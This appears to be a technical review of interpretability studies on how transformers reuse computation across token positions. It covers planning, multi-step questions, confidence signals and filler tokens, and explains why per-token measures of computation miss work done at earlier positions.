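In a simpler task, short-range planning clearly increased with model size. After "Someone who handles financial records is", the model has to choose "an" because the word after it should be "accountant". Qwen3 models with 0.6 and 1.7 billion parameters always chose "a", while the 14-billion-parameter model chose "an" in more than 80% of the cases that required it. Removing features related to the profession made "an" less likely, and multiplying them by five made it more likely in cases where the model had failed. Amplifying random features didn't make "an" more likely in those cases.

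Here, predicting the article that follows "is" requires the profession. If the next column reads the profession from "is" to produce "accountant", this is incidental reuse, the simplest breadcrumb case. But the measured effect was on the article, and the next column could also compute the profession again.

Small models show little sign of a stored rhyme. *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* (Nainani and Watts, 2025) reports that Gemma-2-2B improvises on the same poem task where Claude 3.5 Haiku plans. On programming problems, Gemma-2-2B switches between planning and improvisation, sometimes from one token to the next.

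In *Planning or Improvisation?*, Jacopin (2026) tested open models with up to 2.6 billion parameters. In one experiment on Gemma 2 2B, he injected a feature for a rhyme word at the line break and let the model write the next line. The injected word became the first word of that line in 703 of 720 samples, and in none without the injection. The injection strongly affected the next token but didn't redirect the rhyme at the end of the line.

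Injecting a feature may miss a plan that the model stores in some other form, so Jacopin also replaced the entire hidden state at the line break, at every layer, with the state from a poem that was identical except for the last word of the preceding line. The other poem's rhyme appeared in 11 of 1,260 lines, compared with 4 without the replacement, a difference that could easily be chance. The experiment could have detected a rate of 1.4%. The two poems' states differed, so they contained some information about the last word, but the model didn't use it for the rhyme.

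Training may explain why planning is rare. Hanna and Ameisen suggest that ordinary pretraining does little to encourage planning because the training text always supplies the correct next word. A model that fails to predict "an" still receives "an" as input before predicting "accountant". In reinforcement learning on its own output, the model has to continue from its mistakes, so this training could reward planning more.

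### Questions with two steps

Models also do some of the work of answering factual questions before the final token. *Hopping Too Late* (2024) describes how a model answers a question that leads from the song "Imagine" to John Lennon and then to Yoko Ono. In the early layers, the column for "Imagine" comes to represent Lennon. The middle layers carry that result to the last position, where the later layers produce the answer, Ono.

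Doing the first step in an earlier column frees capacity in the last column but doesn't shorten the serial chain, because the last column can look up Lennon's wife only in layers above the one where "Lennon" first appears.

This also explains how the process can fail. If the first step finishes in too late a layer, its result arrives after the layers that could have used it. The paper tests this with back-patching, which copies a hidden state from a later layer into an earlier layer at the same position and reruns the model from there. This gives the result another pass through the layers it had missed and can correct some wrong answers.

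*Patchscopes* (2024) describes a related experiment on Vicuna 13B. Only 46 of its 1,104 two-step questions qualified, because the model had to represent each fact correctly in isolation. Inserting a representation of the first answer worked best at layers 6 to 16. The paper's explanation is that by the later layers the model has already processed the second step and copied the result to the last position. If so, even the second step happens at a position before the last, though 46 questions are weak evidence for a general rule.

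Lindsey and colleagues tested an intermediate step directly. Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". When they replaced the features for Texas with those for California, the model answered "Sacramento". This change to the substituted state's capital confirms that the answer depends on an intermediate "Texas", but the swap alone doesn't show which column derived it.

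Other models do all the steps at the last token before the answer. *Language models can learn implicit multi-hop reasoning* (2025) uses questions such as who is the instructor of the teacher of the advisor of a named person. Probes for the people along the chain succeeded consistently only at that last token. Their accuracy was low elsewhere, although a few tokens after the person's name could have held intermediate results. The name comes near the end of these questions, so earlier columns have little opportunity to start on the steps. In the "Imagine" example, by contrast, the entity's own column had enough information for the first step.

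The "Imagine" case shows, at most, that the model reuses at a later token what it computed at an earlier one. The model may not need Lennon's name to predict the word after "Imagine", in which case it would be storing the name in preparation for later tokens. But in ordinary text the performer's name often follows a song title, so the model could also have learned to retrieve the name because it helps predict the next word.

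### A confidence judgment, column by column

A model's stated confidence in its answer is a more detailed example. The model could assess the answer only when someone asks for a rating, or store an assessment as soon as the answer is complete. Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues (2026), in *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?*, tested which happens, mainly using Gemma 3 27B and trivia questions. Their prompt contains the question, the answer, a line break, a request for a confidence rating and a final colon, after which the model gives its rating. Because of the causal mask, the column for the line break can't contain any information about the request.

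The experiments suggest the following route through the model's 62 layers:

| Position | Layers | Role |
|---|---|---|
| Answer | up to about 28 | Provides the words and any assessment already made there |
| Line break after the answer | about 21–26 | Gathers information from the answer and holds a confidence signal |
| Final colon | about 30–36 | Retrieves the signal, directly or through tokens in between |
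| Final colon | above 36 | Turns the signal into the requested rating |

Steering toward high or low confidence at the line break raised or lowered the rating, with the largest effect at layers 21 to 25. Steering at the final colon had its largest effect at layers 30 to 35. Steering had no effect at the token just after the line break or at the position that predicts the first token of the answer.

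The hidden state at the line break might hold the content of the answer instead of a judgment about it. To check, Kumaran and colleagues swapped these states between different questions. Replacing the state from a high-confidence answer with one from a low-confidence answer lowered the confidence rating, and the reverse swap raised it. Swaps between answers with the same confidence changed the rating much less, even though they also brought in content from another question. The effect peaked at layer 26.

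The stored signal also reflects more than how probable the answer's tokens were. Six measures based on those probabilities together explained 10% of the variation in the ratings, while the hidden state at the line break explained 38% at layer 40. The final column therefore only has to retrieve the stored assessment and express it on the scale specified in the prompt, rather than assess the answer from the beginning.

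The experiments on Qwen 2.5 7B and Magistral Small, a 24-billion-parameter reasoning model, also suggested that the models store information at the line break. But overwriting Magistral's state there had no clear effect, apparently because its written reasoning held the same information in many places.

Kumaran and colleagues show that the model assesses an answer before anyone requests an assessment, then reuses the result later. They don't show that the model computes the assessment for later use. Whether an answer seems right could help predict what comes next in ordinary text, such as a correction or an explanation, so the signal could be a breadcrumb, computed for that prediction and also useful later.

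### What blocking attention removes

Kumaran and colleagues also traced the route by blocking attention, so that one position could not read another. Using a shorter prompt, they blocked attention in 12 neighboring layers at a time. Preventing the final colon from reading the line break changed up to 21% of ratings. Preventing it from reading the question and answer changed about 10%, no more than blocking an irrelevant token did. They take this as evidence against the model making a fresh assessment at the final colon.

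The excess over the control is only about 11 percentage points, so blocking the direct route left most ratings intact. With the original prompt, which has more than a hundred tokens between the line break and the colon, blocking that route had no effect. The information probably passed through the tokens in between. A null result from blocking can therefore mean either that the model doesn't use a position or that it gets the same information another way.

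Positive results are ambiguous for a different reason. Blocking a position removes access to both its words and anything the model has computed from them. Preventing the line break from reading the answer changed about 20% of ratings, with the largest effect around layers 22 to 28. This may be because the model had already assessed the answer at the answer's tokens, or because it needed the answer's words to make the assessment at the line break. Blocking only the higher layers doesn't show which explanation is right, because information about the original word can persist that far up. Steering at the last token of the answer did affect the rating, which suggests that some of the assessment begins there.

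Another experiment by Kumaran and colleagues avoids the problem by removing the answer's words but keeping what the model had computed from them at the line break. They replaced the input vectors of the answer tokens with averages from other questions, and confidence fell to the lowest level. They then restored the line break's original state at one layer. Confidence partly recovered, most at layer 25, even though the answer's own columns still held the averages. Restoring the next token's state had no effect. The line break must therefore have held enough information to raise the rating without the answer's words.

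The rhyme experiments lack an equivalent test. When Ma and Rui put the line-break state from a poem ending in "fear" into one ending in "fright", it could have contained the sound "-ear", a list of candidate rhymes, or a copy of the word "fear". Any of these could change the second line's rhyme, but the later columns would have to do very different amounts of computation in each case.

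## Do extra tokens that carry no information add usable computation?

Filler tokens avoid the ambiguity of attention-blocking experiments because they carry no information about the problem. Researchers put the same row of dots, or the numbers from 1 to 100, between every question and its answer. This gives the model more positions to compute at. If accuracy rises, the model may have done some of the computation at those positions.

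The filler has to come after the question, because earlier positions can't attend to the question. Filler adds total computation but doesn't raise the limit on serial depth.

A gain in accuracy doesn't prove that filler adds usable computation, because filler also changes the prompt and how the model spreads its attention, and either change could affect the model's response.

### Small models that learned to use dots

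In the first tests on commercial models, in 2023, Claude 2 and GPT-3.5 did no better on common question-answering and mathematics benchmarks with filler tokens than when they answered immediately. In *Let's Think Dot by Dot*, Pfau, Merrill and Bowman (2024) asked whether transformers could learn to use filler tokens.

"Let's Think Dot by Dot" trained a four-layer model with 34 million parameters on a task called 3SUM. Given a list of short digit strings, the model must decide whether any three of them add up to zero in every place, counting 10 and 20 as zero. The strings 12, 34 and 64 qualify because 1 + 3 + 6 and 2 + 4 + 4 both equal 10. Filler dots before the answer let the model do parts of this work in parallel. It can add one pair of strings at each dot, check in the next layer whether a third string completes the sum, and then check at the answer position whether any dot produced a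 match.

When the list had six strings, the model learned the task with or without dots. When it had twelve, the model reached 100% accuracy with dots and 66% without them, close to guessing, even though the models without dots trained for five times as many steps.

To test whether the dots held useful results, Pfau and colleagues froze a trained model and retrained only its last attention layer to answer from fewer dots. Accuracy rose with the number of dots, reaching 98% when 60% of them were available. In a model trained on an easier version of the task that doesn't require filler, 2% of the dots were enough for perfect accuracy. This suggests that the harder version needed more dots because they held useful results, not because of a side effect of the retraining.

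Models had difficulty learning this method. Those trained only on sequences with dots stayed at about 71% on lists of 14 strings, no better than models without filler. Training succeeded when half the examples showed the pair sums written out in place of the dots. Training on written reasoning in which each step depended on earlier results didn't help in eight of nine runs, because a model processes the dots in parallel and can't use them to reproduce such a procedure. If most reasoning in ordinary text works this way, that could explain why the 2023 models gained nothing.

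*Reading Between the Dots* (Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks, 2026) summarizes a related approach by Goyal and colleagues, who added a special pause token in training. Models pretrained with pause tokens improved on several benchmarks, but adding them only during fine-tuning gave mixed results.

The multiplication experiment by Wu and colleagues suggests that models learn to use filler through the training signal from later positions. Extra padding zeros helped the ordinary model but hurt the myopic one. The zeros came after each number's other digits, so they worked like filler. A position in the middle of the padding only has to predict another zero, so the signal to work on the product there has to come from errors at later positions, and myopic training blocks that signal. Wu and colleagues conclude that pre-caching is responsible for computation on filler tokens.

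### Gains in models not trained on filler

Later commercial models began to benefit from filler without special training. Brauer and colleagues cite Ryan Greenblatt's finding that 300 counting tokens raised Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy on three-step factual questions from 18% to 34%. They then studied two large open-weight models, DeepSeek V3 and Kimi K2, because researchers can read their hidden states.

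The experiments used four tasks. In the first, the model adds a number to a numerical fact, as in "the age at which Mozart died plus 93". In the second, it adds the atomic numbers of two elements. In the third, it recalls a name and gives one of its letters, such as the last letter of the capital of Haryana. In the fourth, which requires no recalled facts, it uses equations such as "ab = 51; da = 2ab − 21" to find a value such as 3da − 79. The table compares accuracy without filler with accuracy in the best reported filler condition.

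| Task | DeepSeek V3 | Kimi K2 |
|---|---|---|
| One fact plus a number | 54% → 72% | – |
| Sum of two facts | 21% → 24% | 27% → 36% |
| Letter in a recalled name | 61% → 70% | 69% → 75% |
| System of equations | 31% → 61% | 18% → 36% |

Kimi K2 received easier equations, so the last row doesn't compare the two models. Extra tokens also helped Kimi K2.5, a successor trained to reason in writing, when the researchers suppressed its written reasoning. Its accuracy rose from 39% to 48% on sums of two facts and from 31% to 46% on equations. Qwen 3 480B, a model of similar scale, improved a little on the letter task and not at all on addition.

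Accuracy rose with the length of the filler, leveled off and eventually fell. On the first task, DeepSeek V3 reached about 72% with anywhere from 100 to 500 filler items, so filler beyond the first 100 added computation without improving accuracy. At an estimated two operations per active parameter per token, 100 dots add about 7.4 trillion operations, 100 times the computation at the answer position.

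Dots, numbers in order and the alphabet helped about equally on this task, but accuracy was about 10 points lower with scrambled numbers or letters. On sums of two facts, filler numbers in order corrected about 9% of DeepSeek V3's answers, but the net accuracy gain was only about 3 points, so the filler must also have made many correct answers wrong.

### What the filler positions hold

Brauer and colleagues used the logit lens to see what the models stored at the filler tokens. This method applies the model's final output step to a hidden state from an earlier layer to show what tokens that state would favor.

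On sums of two facts, the first atomic number appeared early in the filler, the second appeared later, and the sum appeared in the last layers, just before the answer. With ten dots, the first number was most readable at the label that introduces the filler, where it was the top number in 79% of DeepSeek V3's correct answers. The second was most readable at one of the dots (58%), and the sum at the answer position (88%). The extra positions therefore seem to have given the two facts separate places, while the addition still happened mainly at the answer position.

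When DeepSeek V3 answered wrongly, both facts usually still appeared in the readings from the filler positions, but their sum did not. In the pooled readings from all filler positions, the sum was among the five strongest numbers for 44% of correct answers and 7% of wrong ones. The model had recalled the facts but failed to add them, which may be why filler helped it so little on this task.

The equations give the best evidence that the filler holds computed results and not just copies of the question. In the example above, the chain of values is

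$$51 \rightarrow 102 \rightarrow 81 \rightarrow 243 \rightarrow 164$$

The prompt contains only the first of these values. In such problems, the given value was among the five strongest numbers at the filler in 22% of cases, and the middle value (81 here) in 95%. An earlier column could have computed the middle value, because its definition comes before the question. But the next value (243) depends on the question, which comes last, and it appeared in 86% of cases. The model must have computed that value at the end of the question or later.

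Brauer and colleagues also tested whether an observer could recover these values without knowing them in advance. They combined the logit-lens readings across the filler and gave the 50 strongest tokens to a second language model, without the question or the answer. When the original model had answered correctly, the second model's first two guesses included the right values 82% to 94% of the time, depending on the task and the original model. When the list came from a different question, accuracy fell to about 1%. On sums of two facts, the second model relied heavily on context such as the names of elements. With only the numbers from the DeepSeek V3 lists, it found both facts 36% of the time instead of 82%.

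Brauer and colleagues tested whether the model uses these values by pairing questions that had the same arithmetic but different hidden values, then replacing the keys and values stored at one question's filler with those from the other. On the equations, the other question's answer rose from 236th to 15th when next tokens were ranked by probability. The model's answer changed in 35% of cases but matched the other question's answer in only 6%. Most changes therefore disrupted the calculation instead of cleanly replacing a value in it.

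It also mattered where in the filler a value was stored. On sums of two facts with 50 dots, replacing the stored states at all 53 filler positions (the dots and a few formatting tokens) moved the other question's answer up 70 places. Replacing only the 12 positions where the first fact was readable moved it up 65 places, and replacing only the other 41 moved it up 12. This is good evidence that the answer position reads specific facts from specific filler positions.

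It is less clear how models acquired this ability. Dots followed by the answer to a hard question are probably rare in ordinary training text, so models seem unlikely to have practiced this directly. Circuit sharing could explain it, because the weights that learned to work out answers at ordinary positions also run at the dots. The order in which values appear across layers fits this explanation. Without filler, DeepSeek V3 works through a chain of equations at the answer position, with early values in lower layers and later ones in higher layers. With 25 dots, the values appear in the same layer order but are spread across the dots.

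### Seventeen kinds of filler

In *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought*, Baherwani, Goldstein and Panda (2026) found a less regular pattern. They gave Qwen3-235B, an open-weight model from Alibaba, 17 kinds of filler, including Fibonacci numbers, digits of pi, animal names and random tokens. The tasks were multiplying two four-digit numbers, evaluating expressions with five to seven operations and counting the variables in a piece of code.

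With 100 filler tokens and ten worked examples in the prompt, 12 kinds of filler raised multiplication accuracy and five lowered it, for an average gain of 0.8 points. The kinds that lowered accuracy most without worked examples tended to raise it most with them, and vice versa. All 17 kinds helped with counting variables. None helped with the long expressions, where accuracy without filler was about 11%.

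Every kind of extra token supplied about the same number of positions, so the number of positions can't be all that matters. The choice of tokens also affects how well the model can use those positions, or changes its answers in some other way.

Baherwani and colleagues also tested 13 models with the numbers from 1 to 100 as filler. The table shows results for six of those models when the prompt included ten worked examples.

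| Model | Long expressions | Multiplication |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 45.8% → 57.0% | 71.8% → 81.8% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 51.0% → 61.7% | 96.0% → 97.0% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 34.5% → 32.7% | 70.6% → 77.9% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 23.4% → 22.8% | 92.0% → 95.1% |
| GLM-5 | 11.9% → 13.4% | 42.2% → 39.2% |
| Qwen3-235B | 11.0% → 9.7% | 69.6% → 69.2% |

The largest gain in the study, 30 points for Claude Opus 4.6 on long expressions, is probably mostly an artifact. When the model wrote the filler itself, it reasoned in words before answering in about 90% of cases, despite being asked to answer directly. The researchers discarded those answers, so the remaining problems were probably easier. For Opus 4.5, they could supply the start of the answer, which almost eliminated written reasoning, so its gains of 10 and 11 points are more reliable.

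Attempts to train Qwen3-235B to use filler failed. Reinforcement learning improved its multiplication, but afterwards it scored 73.6% with filler and 73.2% without, a difference well within chance on 10,000 problems. This training rewarded only the answer tokens, but their gradients could still change what the model computed at the filler. Myopic training blocks that route. Training the model to imitate Claude Opus 4.5's filler didn't work either. As with the small models on 3SUM, having filler positions where it could prepare wasn't enough for the model to learn to use them.

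### Extra computation or different behavior?

Filler tokens might improve answers even if the model does no useful computation at their positions. For example, they could make the model follow the answer format more closely or attend less to distracting parts of the prompt.

Filler tokens can change a model's behavior. Qwen3.5-397B solved 90.6% of the multiplication problems without filler, but almost none after lists of animals, fruits or colors. The lists made it abandon the short answer format and produce very long outputs, so other kinds of filler might reinforce the format.

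In a different experiment, Baherwani and colleagues asked Qwen3-235B to respond "N/A" instead of the product whenever the product was odd. It never did so without filler, but with filler it did so for 98.8% of the odd products, while its accuracy on the remaining problems fell from 69% to 52%. This check takes very little computation, because a product is odd only if both numbers end in an odd digit. The jump therefore looks more like the model starting to follow an instruction it had ignored than gaining room to compute. On the same task, Claude Opus 4.5 improved from 33.5% to 44.5% without losing accuracy on the other products, which is harder to explain as a change in behavior.

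One way to separate the two explanations is to move the filler in front of the question. The prompt then contains the same tokens, but the model can't use them to work on a question it hasn't read yet. Brauer and colleagues found no gain from filler in that position. For Claude Opus 4.5, repeating the word "pause" after the question raised multiplication accuracy by 8.9 points, compared with 1.6 points when the filler came before it. On long expressions, the same filler raised accuracy by 6.7 points after the question and lowered it by 1.6 before it. Removing the sentence that told the model about the filler made almost no difference to the gain.

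These results favor the explanation that filler adds usable computation, but they don't rule out that it only changes the model's behavior. Filler right before the answer may influence the response more than filler further back, even if the model does no usable computation there.

A stricter control keeps the filler in place but blocks it from attending to the question. When Baherwani and colleagues did this with counting filler and no worked examples, Qwen3-235B kept nearly all of its gain on multiplication. It scored 42.1% without filler, 50.4% with filler and 49.5% when the filler couldn't attend to the question. In a separate test that blocked the filler from attending to the entire preceding prompt, the corresponding scores were 57.3%, 60.9% and 60.7%. The filler positions had no access to the numbers being multiplied, so they can't have been used to compute the product. Baherwani and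 colleagues suggest that the gain may come from changes in how the model distributes its attention, or from the shift in the answer's position.

They also cite Shi and colleagues, who attribute gains from meaningless tokens to shifts in feedforward-layer activations and reproduced the gains by intervening on the model as it ran. This also suggests that some gains don't depend on having more positions to compute at.

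Replacing the stored filler states with those from another question tests whether they hold results specific to the question or only change the model's behavior in general. The filler tokens and answer format are the same for both questions, so a general change in behavior wouldn't move the answer toward the other question's answer. In DeepSeek V3, the answer did move that way, so the filler states held question-specific results and the answer depended on them.

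That dependence still doesn't show how much of the gain comes from computation at the filler tokens. In layer 40 of DeepSeek V3, without filler, 15.8% of the answer position's attention goes to the question. With filler, only 3% to 4% does. Much of that attention moves to the filler tokens, which themselves attend to the question. The filler could therefore affect the answer partly by relaying information that the answer position would otherwise have gotten directly from the question.

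Neither study applied both tests to the same model. DeepSeek V3 may compute at the filler tokens, while another effect may explain most of Qwen3-235B's multiplication result. Preventing DeepSeek V3's filler tokens from attending to the equations would show how much of its 30-point gain depends on computation at those tokens.

### Filler compared with written reasoning

On the small models' tasks, filler did almost as well as written reasoning. Both reached 100% on 3SUM. Pfau and colleagues also used a task in which the model counts pairs that add up to zero, after undoing a shift applied to every digit. The prompt specifies the shift only at the end, so the columns for the digits can't start on the sums. The filler repeated the shifted input with dots in between, which added no new information. The best of five runs gave these results:

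| Condition | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Written reasoning | 95.1% |
| Filler | 93.6% |
| Immediate answer | 78.7% |
| Always guessing the most common answer | 63% |

Filler tokens gave about 91% of the improvement that written reasoning did. But Pfau and colleagues chose both tasks because the work can be split across many positions and done in parallel.

Baherwani and colleagues report that filler helps large models much less than written reasoning does on the same problems. One reason is that a dot is the same whatever the model has just computed, so it can't carry a result back to the first layer as a token of written reasoning can. This is also true when the model writes a fixed number of dots itself, one at a time. When Kimi K2.5 wrote 25 dots this way on the equations, its accuracy rose from 28.7% to 39.2%, although these figures exclude the 29% of attempts that broke the required format.

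The hidden states of DeepSeek V3 reflect this difference. When the model writes out its reasoning on the equations, each value appears there just before the model writes it. When it writes dots instead, the values appear through the layers in the same order as when it answers immediately. The comparison averages over 500 examples of a single task, and Brauer and colleagues don't claim it proves that the two methods use different algorithms.

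## What do per-token cost measures miss, and what could replace them?

A per-token measure estimates the computation behind a token from what happens in that token's own column. Researchers can take four kinds of reading there:

- The decoding layer is the lowest layer at which a readout of the hidden state gives the token that the model goes on to produce.
- The deletion count is the number of layers at that position that a researcher can't skip without changing the output.
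- The feature count is the number of learned features active in the hidden states at that position.
- The traced path is the longest chain of features or network components leading back from the output, in which each affects the next.

When a column reuses earlier results, each reading leaves out part of the work, and the structure of the grid determines which part.

### The layer where the answer appears

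Within one pass, the decoding layer, where an answer becomes readable, is an upper bound on serial depth. Stored results only move upward, so an answer readable at layer 40 took at most 40 layer-steps, however many positions contributed. The true depth may be lower, because the model may hold the answer for several layers in a form that the readout doesn't recognize.

This measure doesn't count work done in parallel. Its value would still be 40 even if a thousand earlier columns had each done relevant computation in layers 1 to 39. It also doesn't count earlier computation whose results came back through written tokens, because a token enters the next column at the bottom of the grid, however much computation produced it.

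Chen, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Think Deep, Not Just Long*, use a version of this reading to measure reasoning effort. They apply the logit lens at every layer and compare the resulting probabilities $p_{t,l}$ with the final ones, $p_{t,L}$. Their measure of difference is the Jensen–Shannon divergence (JSD), which is zero for identical distributions. A token's settling depth is the first layer at which the divergence is no more than 0.5:

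$$c_t = \min\{\,l : \mathrm{JSD}(p_{t,L},\, p_{t,l}) \le 0.5\,\}$$

A token settles at the first layer whose prediction comes close to the final one, even if the prediction moves away again in the next layer. A token that settles in roughly the last 15% of layers counts as a "deep-thinking token". In OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, which has 36 layers, that means layer 31 or later.

In one answer from this model, words such as "and" and "is" settled early, while tokens after "+" or "=" settled late. The result, "13", settled late when it first appeared but in progressively lower layers as the model repeated it, probably because later columns could copy it from the text. The lower settling depth may be a fair estimate of the effort the repetition took, but it doesn't include the reasoning that produced the first "13".

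Chen and colleagues also found that responses with a larger share of deep-thinking tokens were more often correct. Across 32 combinations of model and benchmark, the share's average correlation with accuracy was 0.69, compared with −0.59 for response length. They sorted the responses into five groups, so each correlation is based on five points. This supports using the share to pick good answers, but not to measure computation, because two responses can have the same share even if one is ten times as long and took about ten times as much computation.

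### Deleted layers, active features and traced paths

Unlike the decoding layer, the deletion count can understate serial depth even within one pass. In the confidence experiments on Gemma 3 27B, the model stored an assessment at an earlier line break and retrieved it at the final colon. If skipping layers 1 to 29 at the colon alone left the confidence rating unchanged, at most 33 of the 62 layers would count as necessary. But the assessment may have gone through 26 layers at the line break before reaching the colon, so the full chain could have 59 layer-steps. The decoding layer's index includes the layers that the chain passed through at other tokens, whereas the deletion count includes only the layers needed at the final token.

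The feature count doesn't set a limit on depth or total work. A feature that represents a sum looks the same whether the column added the numbers or copied the result. The count can also be too high, because some active features may do nothing for the current output. For example, OthelloGPT encodes board squares that are irrelevant to the next move. Rofin and colleagues attribute this mostly to circuit sharing. The number of active features also depends on the tool that extracts them, since a larger dictionary may split one feature into several.

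Path tracing recovers earlier computation only if it crosses positions. A trace that stays at one position treats everything attention brings in as a starting point, like the words of the prompt. Tracing those results back to where the model computed them is harder because the number of routes grows quickly with distance. Wu and colleagues write the gradient between two positions as a sum over all routes through the positions in between. If the two positions are ten apart, a route can include or skip each of the nine in between, which gives $2^9 = 512$ routes before counting the choice of layers. Each layer can move information between positions only once, so a two-layer model can use only ten of these routes, while a model with ten or more layers can use all 512.

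The longest path in a trace gives only the depth of the computation, even if the trace is complete. To estimate total work, a researcher would have to collect all the paths that matter and count each computation on them only once.

| Reading at one position | Serial depth within the pass | Parallel work in earlier columns | Work returned through written tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decoding layer | Not understated, may be overstated | Missed | Missed |
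| Deletion count | May be understated | Missed | Missed |
| Feature count | No limit either way | Missed | Missed |
| Longest traced path | Recovered if the trace crosses positions | Only one branch included | Missed unless the trace continues through the text |

### A tally for the sine task

The sine task shows how much a measurement at one position can differ from the total. Each of its 64 positions has probability $p$ of needing the sum of the ten preceding sines.

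A model that prepares every sine evaluates 64 of them per sequence. A model that computes them on demand evaluates ten at each position that needs the sum, or about $64 \times 10 \times p = 640p$ per sequence on average. (The exact figure is $585p$, because the first ten positions have fewer than ten numbers before them.) The two methods evaluate the same number of sines on average when $p$ is about 0.1.

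An ordinary computer program could do better by computing each sine when it first needs it and saving the result. A given sine is never needed with probability $(1-p)^{10}$, so this takes about $64(1-(1-p)^{10})$ evaluations:

| $p$ | Preparing every sine | Computing on demand | Computing on demand and saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 64 | 6.4 | 6.1 |
| 0.1 | 64 | 64 | 42 |
| 0.3 | 64 | 192 | 62 |
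| 1.0 | 64 | 640 | 64 |

The on-demand method that Wu and colleagues describe can't save its results for later positions. It computes the sines in the second of the model's two layers, and later positions would need a third layer to read them.

At $p = 0.01$, preparing takes ten times as many evaluations as computing on demand, yet the trained model still prepares because the extra evaluations add no running time. The feedforward part of its first layer has about 131,000 weights, and the hardware multiplies by all of them at every position, whether or not they are used to compute a sine.

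Training doesn't penalize the number of evaluations either, only prediction errors and, slightly, large weights. The same weights compute a given sine at all 64 positions, so the model has to learn them only once. Computing sines on demand would require computing ten of them in one feedforward step, so the constraint is how much one layer can compute at one position, not the total number of evaluations across the sequence. That total would matter in a system that could skip unneeded work, as an ordinary program can.

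Preparation can still compete with a position's own prediction, but the two compete little in the sine task, because a position with the switch off only has to return its own number.

Measuring computation at a single position gives a misleading comparison of the two methods. At the position where the model needs the sum, a preparing model evaluates none of the ten sines in it, while an on-demand model evaluates all ten. Preparation therefore seems to need fewer evaluations at every value of $p$, including 0.01, where it takes ten times as many in total. The serial chain has two layer-steps in both cases, so a measure of depth wouldn't distinguish the methods.

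### Marginal and amortized cost

Amortized analysis is a standard way in computer science to analyze operations whose running time depends on earlier ones. Robert Tarjan set it out in *Amortized Computational Complexity* (1985). It divides the total time for a sequence of operations among them, rather than measuring only the slowest one.

Take a stack of items and an operation that removes any number of items from the top and then adds one. A single operation might remove a thousand items. But a program can remove an item only after adding it, so $n$ operations on an initially empty stack take at most $2n$ steps, or two per operation. Tarjan's method tracks this with a potential $\Phi$, a number that works like savings. If operation $i$ has actual cost $c_i$, its amortized cost is

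$$\hat c_i = c_i + \Phi_i - \Phi_{i-1}$$

For the stack, $\Phi$ is the number of items. An operation that removes $k$ items and adds one takes $k+1$ steps and changes the potential by $1-k$, so its amortized cost is always 2.

Now suppose a transformer computes a result for 100 units of work and 50 later tokens each spend 1 unit reading it. The total is 150 units, and there are three reasonable figures for the cost of one of these tokens:

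| Figure | Calculation | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| 101 | $100 + 1$ | How much work does the token take if nothing is stored yet? |
| 1 (marginal) | $1$ | How much work does one more token add once the result is stored? |
| 3 (amortized) | $(100 + 50)/50$ | How much work did each use take on average in this text? |

The figure of 101 applies to the first use of a result, or to a very short text. The marginal cost matters when deciding whether a model that already has the result should use it once more. The amortized cost is useful for comparing ways of producing all 50 tokens. For example, computing the result separately for each token would take 5,000 units in total instead of 150.

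An amortized figure is less reliable for stored results than for the stack. In the stack, the analysis counts each item's removal when the program adds the item, so the bound holds wherever the sequence stops. In the transformer, the step that takes the most computation comes first, and the figure of 3 per reading holds only if all 50 readings take place. If the text ends after five, the figure is 21. The sine task has the same problem. At $p = 1$, the model uses each prepared sine about ten times, so it makes about 0.1 evaluations per use, but at $p = 0.01$ it makes about ten.

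Dividing the 100 units of shared work also requires a convention, because all 50 tokens depend on it. An equal split adds 2 units to each token's marginal 1, for 3 per token. Assigning all the shared work to the first token that uses it gives that token 101 units and the others 1 each. The total is 150 either way. The marginal computation alone adds up to only 50, because it excludes the shared work.

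The Shapley value, a rule from game theory, assigns each user the average amount it would add to the total over every order in which the users could arrive. Each of the 50 tokens comes first, and so adds the shared 100 units, in one fiftieth of the orders. Each is therefore assigned $1 + 100/50 = 3$ units, the same as in an equal split. The two rules differ when tokens use different results. If ten of the tokens also needed a second result that took 40 units, the Shapley value would assign those ten an extra 4 units each, while an equal split would assign all 50 tokens an extra 0.8. Causal experiments can show which tokens depend on which results, but not which rule for dividing the computation is correct.

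### Who needed the result first

Reading an earlier column's result takes 1 unit at the later token, whether the result is a breadcrumb or was pre-cached. A cost measure at the later token therefore misses the earlier work just as completely when the reuse is incidental as when the earlier column prepared for it. A small myopia gap suggests that breadcrumbs are nearly enough, but it doesn't make the measure any more complete.

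Breadcrumbs and pre-caching differ in whether the column that computed a result uses it for its own prediction. Removing a breadcrumb changes that prediction, so deleting layers or tracing paths there can detect it. Neither method will find a pre-cached result from that column's output, because the column's prediction doesn't depend on it. A feature count might detect it, since it includes every active feature, but it wouldn't show what the feature was for.

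This affects any attempt to correct a per-token measure by adding it up over the text. If the measure traces each output back only within its own column, the sum in the example with 50 readers includes all 150 units when the result was a breadcrumb, but only 50 when it was prepared. If the traces can cross positions, each of the 50 leads back to the same 100 units, so the sum overcounts the work as 5,050 units unless the researcher removes the duplicates.

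The distinction also affects how much computation the model would save if later tokens no longer needed the result. A model that needed the result anyway would save only the 50 units spent reading it, while one that had computed it for the later tokens could save all 150 in a system that can skip unused work. The ratio $Q(w)$ compares a feature's effect on later predictions with its effect on the next one. It can help distinguish the two cases, but it doesn't measure how much computation went into the feature.

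### Counting every position and layer that matters

The obvious replacement for a per-token measure is one that covers a whole stretch of text, or window. A researcher could disturb the hidden state in each cell of the grid and count the cells where this changes the answer.

Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025), in *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, made maps of this kind. They replaced the hidden state at one position and layer with an average over many texts, and measured how much the probabilities of the answer tokens changed. The average contains almost no information about the current problem. On an arithmetic problem given to Llama 3.1 8B, all the tokens mattered about equally up to the middle layers, and almost none mattered in later layers.

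The number of cells in such a map doesn't measure work. Like blocking attention, erasing a state removes the original word along with anything the model has computed from it. If the final column reads the word "Italy" at layer 20, erasing the state in the "Italy" column at any lower layer can change the answer, even if the layers in between only passed the word along. In that case, the count measures how long the model kept the word. The count can also be too low, because if the model holds a result in two places, erasing either one may have no effect, so the count may include neither.

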